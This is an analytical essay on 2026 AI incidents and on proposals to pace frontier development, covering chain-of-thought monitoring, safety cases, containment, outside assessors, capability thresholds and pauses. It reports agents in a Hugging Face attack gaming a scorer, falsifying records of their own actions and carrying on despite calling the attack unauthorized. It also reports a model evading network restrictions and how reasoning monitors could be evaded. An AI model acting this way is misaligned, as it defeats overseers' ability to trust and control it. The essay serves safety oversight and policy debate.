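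The Hugging Face case shows how useful agents' written reasoning can be. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others wrote that it was unethical and refused to take part. Without this text, investigators would have found it much harder to learn that most of the attackers were trying to fool the scorer.

OpenAI tries to keep the reasoning honest by not rewarding or penalizing models for what it contains. If training penalized a model for writing about cheating, the model might learn to cheat without writing about it. But *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, gives several reasons why monitoring the reasoning might work less well over time. For example, developers reward models for reasoning briefly, so models could leave out steps a monitor needs, and larger models may need written reasoning less.

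In September, Pachocki (2026) reported in *An Alien Mind* that something like this was happening, and that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

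The second of these points differs from an earlier, more hopeful finding. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this lack of control as reassuring, since a model that can't control what it writes will find it hard to hide a plan. Both can be true if models still find this difficult but are improving. In that case, the reassurance will last only until models gain enough control to hide a plan, and nobody knows when that will be.

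Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to slow the decline, or make up for it by combining written reasoning with measurements of activity inside the model. He also says GPT-6 Astra is much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack. But a developer needs a way to check such a claim, and Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how much people can trust their monitoring.

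Losing the written reasoning might matter less for simple misbehaviour. In their work with public conversations, Williams and colleagues also graded answers for misalignment without showing the grader the reasoning. The average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, which could be due to chance. The loss would probably matter more for deception, because a model's actions can look innocent unless one knows why it took them.

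### Survivable warnings, or luck

One can read this record as a success for gradual development. People recovered from every failure. The models were capable enough to cause real trouble but not lasting disaster, and developers gained new tests, better monitoring and a clearer idea of which kinds of training encourage cheating. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". People who think advanced AI will arrive gradually expect such events before anything worse.

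The agents also weren't hiding from people very carefully. They tried to alter the records of their own actions, and more than 7% of the records investigators studied contained false output. But the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, and the falsifications investigators found were obvious trials. This is unlike the patient concealment Yudkowsky expects from a misaligned AI, but it is only weak evidence against him, because the agents were trying to pass a test rather than take over.

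A less comforting reading is that OpenAI was lucky, and that the damage stayed limited partly because of what the agents happened to be trying to do. Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the attack, thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to deceive human investigators (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). She fears the attack may be the last clear warning. She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which could eventually lead to a takeover. Her forecast is a personal judgement, and some readers questioned how a hidden operation would lead to a takeover, but her concern about stealth doesn't depend on the six-month figure.

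Having survived so far is also weak evidence that the next incident will be safe. If each of four failures had a 20% chance of doing permanent damage, there would still be about a 41% chance of avoiding it in all four. A longer record would be more reassuring if later failures were no more dangerous than earlier ones. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over what he says were 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right and the incidents were independent and equally dangerous, surviving all 80 would suggest a risk of less than about 4% each. But models are becoming more capable, so surviving early incidents is probably weak evidence about the risk from later ones.

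Both readings are partly right. The warnings came in a survivable form, and several came before the worst harm. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden messages in May and a security alert in June, and the company had already built monitors that might have stopped the attack. It had also learned from its long-running model that persistent agents look for ways round restrictions, but it didn't use that lesson to protect the cybersecurity tests in time. OpenAI didn't act on these warnings, so luck mattered, and Robinson's criticism of trial and error is strongest here.

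The record supports small, closely watched trials more than wide release. ChatGPT's users quickly exposed its flattery, but OpenAI learned about persistent, deceptive or uncontrolled agents from its own tests and internal use. Those lessons required someone to watch the agents while there was still time to stop them, and the Medicare case shows that a company can have all the evidence in its own records for weeks without knowing it.

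## Can the steps be kept small?

Developers can't control how much AI improves with each increase in research and computing power. But they decide how much larger to make the next training run, how long to study the result, and when to release it. The same progress can therefore reach the public as a series of small changes or one large one.

### The gap between internal and public models

Developers usually have better models than the public, because they test a new model before releasing it. A steady delay doesn't make progress look sudden, but a long pause in releases can. Suppose a company's best model improves by 15 points a year on some index, and the public gets each improvement two months after the company's staff. The public is always 2.5 points behind but sees progress at the same rate. If the company then releases nothing for six months before going back to its usual delay, the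 public sees a gain of 7.5 points in a day.

The gap also widens if progress speeds up. At 30 points a year, the same two-month delay leaves the public 5 points behind. Such a speedup may already be happening, since METR estimated that capabilities inside Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had until late 2025.

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, warned in a 2025 report on internal deployment that a company could privately use its own AI to speed up its research, and that outsiders might not notice how far ahead it was. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that could look like a one-off jump to anyone who followed only public models.

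Withholding a model can also make the steps larger. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Holding back such a model seems clearly right, but it left the public with one larger step instead of two smaller ones.

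Developers can still tell people what such a model can do, by publishing test results or letting independent researchers study it inside the company. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November, it included a model the public didn't have. Such disclosure helps governments and security experts prepare, but it doesn't give ordinary users any practice with the model.

### Evidence before training

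OpenAI's rules used to focus on release. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before deployment for a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability. Only a model at the more serious "Critical" level also needed them during development.

In August 2026 OpenAI began to rewrite the framework, after GPT-6 Astra came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI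 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. If every task needs 20% more computing power, a company with a fixed number of chips gets about a sixth less done.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training got around its network restrictions. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IThome. Both pauses came after something had gone wrong. To avoid such incidents, a company would need a way to decide beforehand whether a training run was safe to start or continue.

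### Safety cases

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them for decisions about development as well as deployment, so a company might need one before it trains a model.

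OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and how the company investigates misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

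A safety case breaks one broad claim into smaller claims that someone can check. Apollo, for instance, is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
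- If a model reasoned about subversion, monitors could detect it.

These claims depend on one another. If monitors can't detect the reasoning, the lack of attempts seen by staff during internal use is much weaker evidence. If the model recognises the tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence too. The claim about training is valuable because it relies on what the developer rewarded, which researchers can examine even if the model is hiding something. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that it had rewarded some cheating, so that claim can also turn out to be false.

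A safety case for a training run is also difficult to make because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from earlier models and the partly trained one, and that evidence is more convincing if the new model is only slightly more capable than those models. Safety cases therefore work best with small steps and don't replace them.

### Research, internal use and release

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company protects against dangerous behaviour at each stage of a model's life: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

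During research, OpenAI's main aim is to contain the model, which trains inside several layers of isolation without access to the live internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that monitors automatically stop a model's work if they detect that it has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also stop any research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI built this control into the system that runs its models, so it works even if a project's researchers haven't built a way to stop the job.

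Containment matters less during internal deployment, because employees may let the model use the internet, the company's chat system and its code. IThome reports that OpenAI relies more at this stage on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. It watches especially for models that evade restrictions or send sensitive information where they shouldn't. After release, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse by the public, and against misalignment on a much larger scale.

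The three stages are a sensible response to the incidents of 2026, most of which happened before release. A fast stop button would have helped less in those cases than you might expect from the 35-second figure, because someone has to notice the behaviour before they can stop it. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal went unnoticed for weeks. Automatic stops help more, at least for the kinds of behaviour that monitors can detect.

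IThome also reports that OpenAI thinks safety cases slow down releases but make the company more confident in what it releases. This differs from the earlier emphasis on releasing a system, finding its faults and correcting them. Developers still learn from experience, but they have to show what they learned before taking the next step.

### Outside assessors

Developers have strong incentives to find their own safety cases convincing. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its systems from inside the company.

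Apollo is sending six people for four months. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses after training, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models while they train. ITPro reports that the assessors may see unreleased models, source code and training data where they need them, and may talk to the staff responsible.

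Apollo's terms for publishing its findings on OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, are fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

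Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of what Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Altman had said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Assessors who see only selected material may not be able to follow up an unexpected problem as an employee could. The Hugging Face investigation had already shown how much a narrow scope can leave out.

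### Proposals to slow the frontier

Safety cases slow development only when the evidence is missing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should also deliberately slow how quickly they make models more capable, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed embedded evaluators, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and cooperation with China on safety while the US kept its restrictions on chip exports.

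His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. A government agency, or a body it licenses, would test and audit the models and could block their training or use. Companies would also have to let in independent evaluators, wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and meet stricter safety standards as their models became more capable.

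Amodei also announced that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei said the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred others.

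Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Pausing releases alone would widen the gap between internal and public models. Anthropic also delayed its next training run, which should keep that gap smaller, although it continued some smaller-scale research.

OpenAI's proposals focus on thresholds. Pachocki suggested in November that developers agree on a level of capability they won't exceed until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing a series of thresholds with proof of sufficient safeguards at each one. They also want limits on how far superintelligent AI exceeds people, because people might not be able to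 control even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A new model is much more capable | Wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one |
| Amodei's safety standards | A model reaches a set level of capability | Meet the matching standards, or an authority can block training or deployment |
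| Pachocki's common limit | Perplexity and other measures reach an agreed level | Stop there until monitoring reaches an agreed milestone |
| Altman and Brockman's thresholds | Capability reaches each level in a series | Show that safeguards are sufficient, starting with monitoring |

### Waiting before the next generation

The waiting period is aimed at AI that improves itself. It gives people time to study a model before that model helps build its successor. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

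The rule sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. AI can go through at most about six generations in a year with a 60-day wait, or about four with a 90-day wait. If each generation made the research software twice as good, it could improve at most 64-fold in a year in the first case and 16-fold in the second. The rule limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves, so a company could put more work into each generation to make up for the wait.

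Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier, with an exemption for safety and security research. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, many more than a company could produce while large training runs take three months or more. The trial will therefore do little to slow progress, but it may show whether staff can follow the rule and whether two weeks of study reveals anything useful.

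The rule also needs a clear definition of a model that advances the frontier. Otherwise, a developer could update its model ten times, making it 3% better each time, and never have to wait, even though the final version would be 34% better than the original. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one that went through a waiting period.

### How a threshold would work

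Suppose developers agree not to train any model with a log-perplexity below 0.70 until they can reliably monitor such models. Pachocki expects important new abilities at around that level, but he didn't name a limit, so the number is only an illustration.

Suppose a developer whose best model scores 0.76 wants to train a larger one. It first trains several small models and uses them to forecast the large model's score. It can go ahead if the forecast is 0.72, but if the forecast is 0.68, it must either show that its monitoring is good enough or plan a smaller run. It can also measure the score during training and stop if the model improves faster than expected.

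The main advantage of using perplexity is that it gives the developer a warning before training begins, even if nobody can predict which new abilities the model will have. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, by contrast, works only once someone has a model that might be able to do it.

Developers also have to decide how often to test their models. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an assessment of the framework's first version, notes that OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that one important ability, learning from examples in a prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a model's risks might change within a threefold increase or less. If a dangerous ability emerged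 over a fivefold increase, testing at every doubling would give developers at least two chances to notice it as it emerged, while testing at every fivefold increase might find nothing at one check and the complete ability at the next.

Deciding what a developer has to prove at the threshold is harder. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to focus on monitoring, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. Every developer will claim to have met a standard that is too vague, but nobody may know how to meet a very strict one, in which case the threshold becomes an indefinite ban on more capable models. Some people would welcome such a ban, but companies are unlikely to agree to one without realizing it.

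### Where thresholds could fail

Different developers' perplexity scores aren't directly comparable. Developers could partly fix this by testing every model on the same secret text and calculating the loss per character instead of per token, which would remove the effect of different vocabularies.

Companies normally want their models to look as capable as possible, but a binding limit would give them a reason to want worse scores, so that they could keep training. A model's score depends partly on the text it was trained on. Pachocki makes the related point that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what they were trained on. If the common test used code, a company could train on less code and stay within the limit while its model improved at biology or persuasion. Testing on several kinds of text would make this harder.

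Outsiders would also need to check the scores. The Greek outlet InfoCom points out that nobody else can verify OpenAI's published figures, because OpenAI measured them on its own private code. Embedded assessors could verify them if companies let them run the test themselves.

A more serious weakness is that a limit based on perplexity can miss progress made outside pretraining. Used alone, it would have allowed nearly all the progress that OpenAI's models made between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Altman and Brockman therefore want to use other evaluations as well. But ordinary tests have the problems that perplexity was supposed to avoid. They become too easy, and they can miss abilities that appear when the model is run with different software.

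Perplexity is also a strange way to limit how far AI exceeds people. People don't practise guessing the next piece of a computer program or need to be good at it, so no score naturally marks the point where a model passes human ability. Someone would have to choose the limit using other evidence about what models at that level can do.

Altman and Brockman don't explain who would enforce the thresholds. Under Amodei's more detailed proposal, a government authority could block a company's training run, but it would depend on companies' risk reports for much of its information. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2 December), Mowshowitz supports independent audits but worries that a company could easily satisfy the law with a report that revealed little. He accuses Anthropic of having already written one safety framework for California's AI law and a different one for its own use.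 He wants Amodei to explain what would give tests and audits real force.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has the opposite worry about enforcement. He calls the plan "Skynet with a press office". He argues that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off, and that the largest companies would write rules that kept smaller rivals out. The first point is a good reason to let courts review an agency's decisions. The second is weaker if the rules resemble the ones Anthropic proposed in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, those would apply only to developers that train very large models and also either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would be exempt, though a company trying to catch up with the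 leaders would eventually face the same costs with less money to pay them.

### The overhang objection

A pause could also make the next step larger. While developers paused training, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas. When training resumed, developers could use all the new chips and ideas at once. People call this buildup an overhang.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman used a version of this argument to explain why OpenAI wanted to build AGI soon, provided that the takeoff was slow. He thought an early start would leave less spare computing power for a sudden leap and make it easier for developers to coordinate.

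Suppose a developer quadruples its computing power every year and trains a new model every six months. Each model then uses twice as much computing power as the last. If the developer skips one, the next model uses four times as much as the last one trained. So Altman is right that a pause can make a step larger. But the model after the pause is no more powerful than the one the developer would have had by that date without the pause, and people have had more time to prepare for it.

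The developer can also avoid the larger step by training the model it skipped and studying it before training the next one. This would take time and money, and would put it at a disadvantage to any developer that went straight to the larger model. So a pause should come with an agreed limit on how quickly all developers can scale up afterwards, which a threshold scheme could provide.

The size of the overhang depends on how long the pause lasts. If better training methods also make computing power three times as effective each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. During a six-week delay like Anthropic's, it grows by about a third, little compared with the hundredfold increases between early GPT models. During a two-year pause, it would grow 144-fold, and developers would be strongly tempted to use all of it.

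But a long pause would probably slow that growth. Companies buy chips because they expect to make money from better AI, so investors would have less reason to fund those purchases if nobody could train larger models. Researchers would also find fewer ways to improve large models if they couldn't build any to test their ideas on. The objection is strongest against a pause that everyone expects to end soon, because companies would keep building data centres to use afterwards.

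Starting early may have increased the amount of computing power available, because ChatGPT drew so much investment into language models. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's supply of chips, which would produce the abundance he had wanted to stay ahead of. He could correctly reply that a company that builds models as the chips arrive leaves no overhang. But then the early start kept the steps smaller by making AI advance faster, which leaves less time to learn from each step.

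In many of Bostrom's (2026) models, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers would spend the pause working on the actual system they were worried about. He considers what is best for people who are already alive, most of whom will otherwise die of age or disease, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept less risk for the sake of speed.

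Bostrom's plan also assumes that developers can safely build and study AGI before they deploy it. The incidents during OpenAI's research make this doubtful, since a model may do damage while its developer is still testing it. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### Developers that don't slow down

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase nearly half of a three-month lead. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and that it often has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

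Google has shown little sign of slowing. It released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If Google reaches a dangerous level of capability first, Anthropic's delay will have made Anthropic's models safer without postponing the danger much.

Amodei hopes that careful companies will influence the others. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those employers often become more interested in it. With the embedded evaluators, this kind of influence worked only in part. OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise though no law required it to, but then gave the evaluators less access than Altman had announced.

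Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Developers are most tempted to continue without adequate safeguards when they face competition. Anthropic did delay training nine months later, showing it was still willing to give up some time, but it chose when and for how long.

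Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it went public. The rise may have had other causes, and investors might have reacted less favorably to a six-month delay.

A law would solve part of the problem by binding every developer in the United States, but it wouldn't bind developers in China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and he rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If a 90-day wait twice a year delayed American progress by the full 90 days each time, a six-month lead would be gone in one year and a twelve-month lead in two. The lead should shrink more slowly than that, because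 researchers could keep working with older models during the wait and China's developers learn partly from American progress.

Mowshowitz thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei suggests, and that it could restrain China in other ways, such as stricter chip controls. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause is about China and how much is about the benefits of AI.

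Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. Anthropic could use a threshold with a specific test, provided it agreed to the test before it knew the result.
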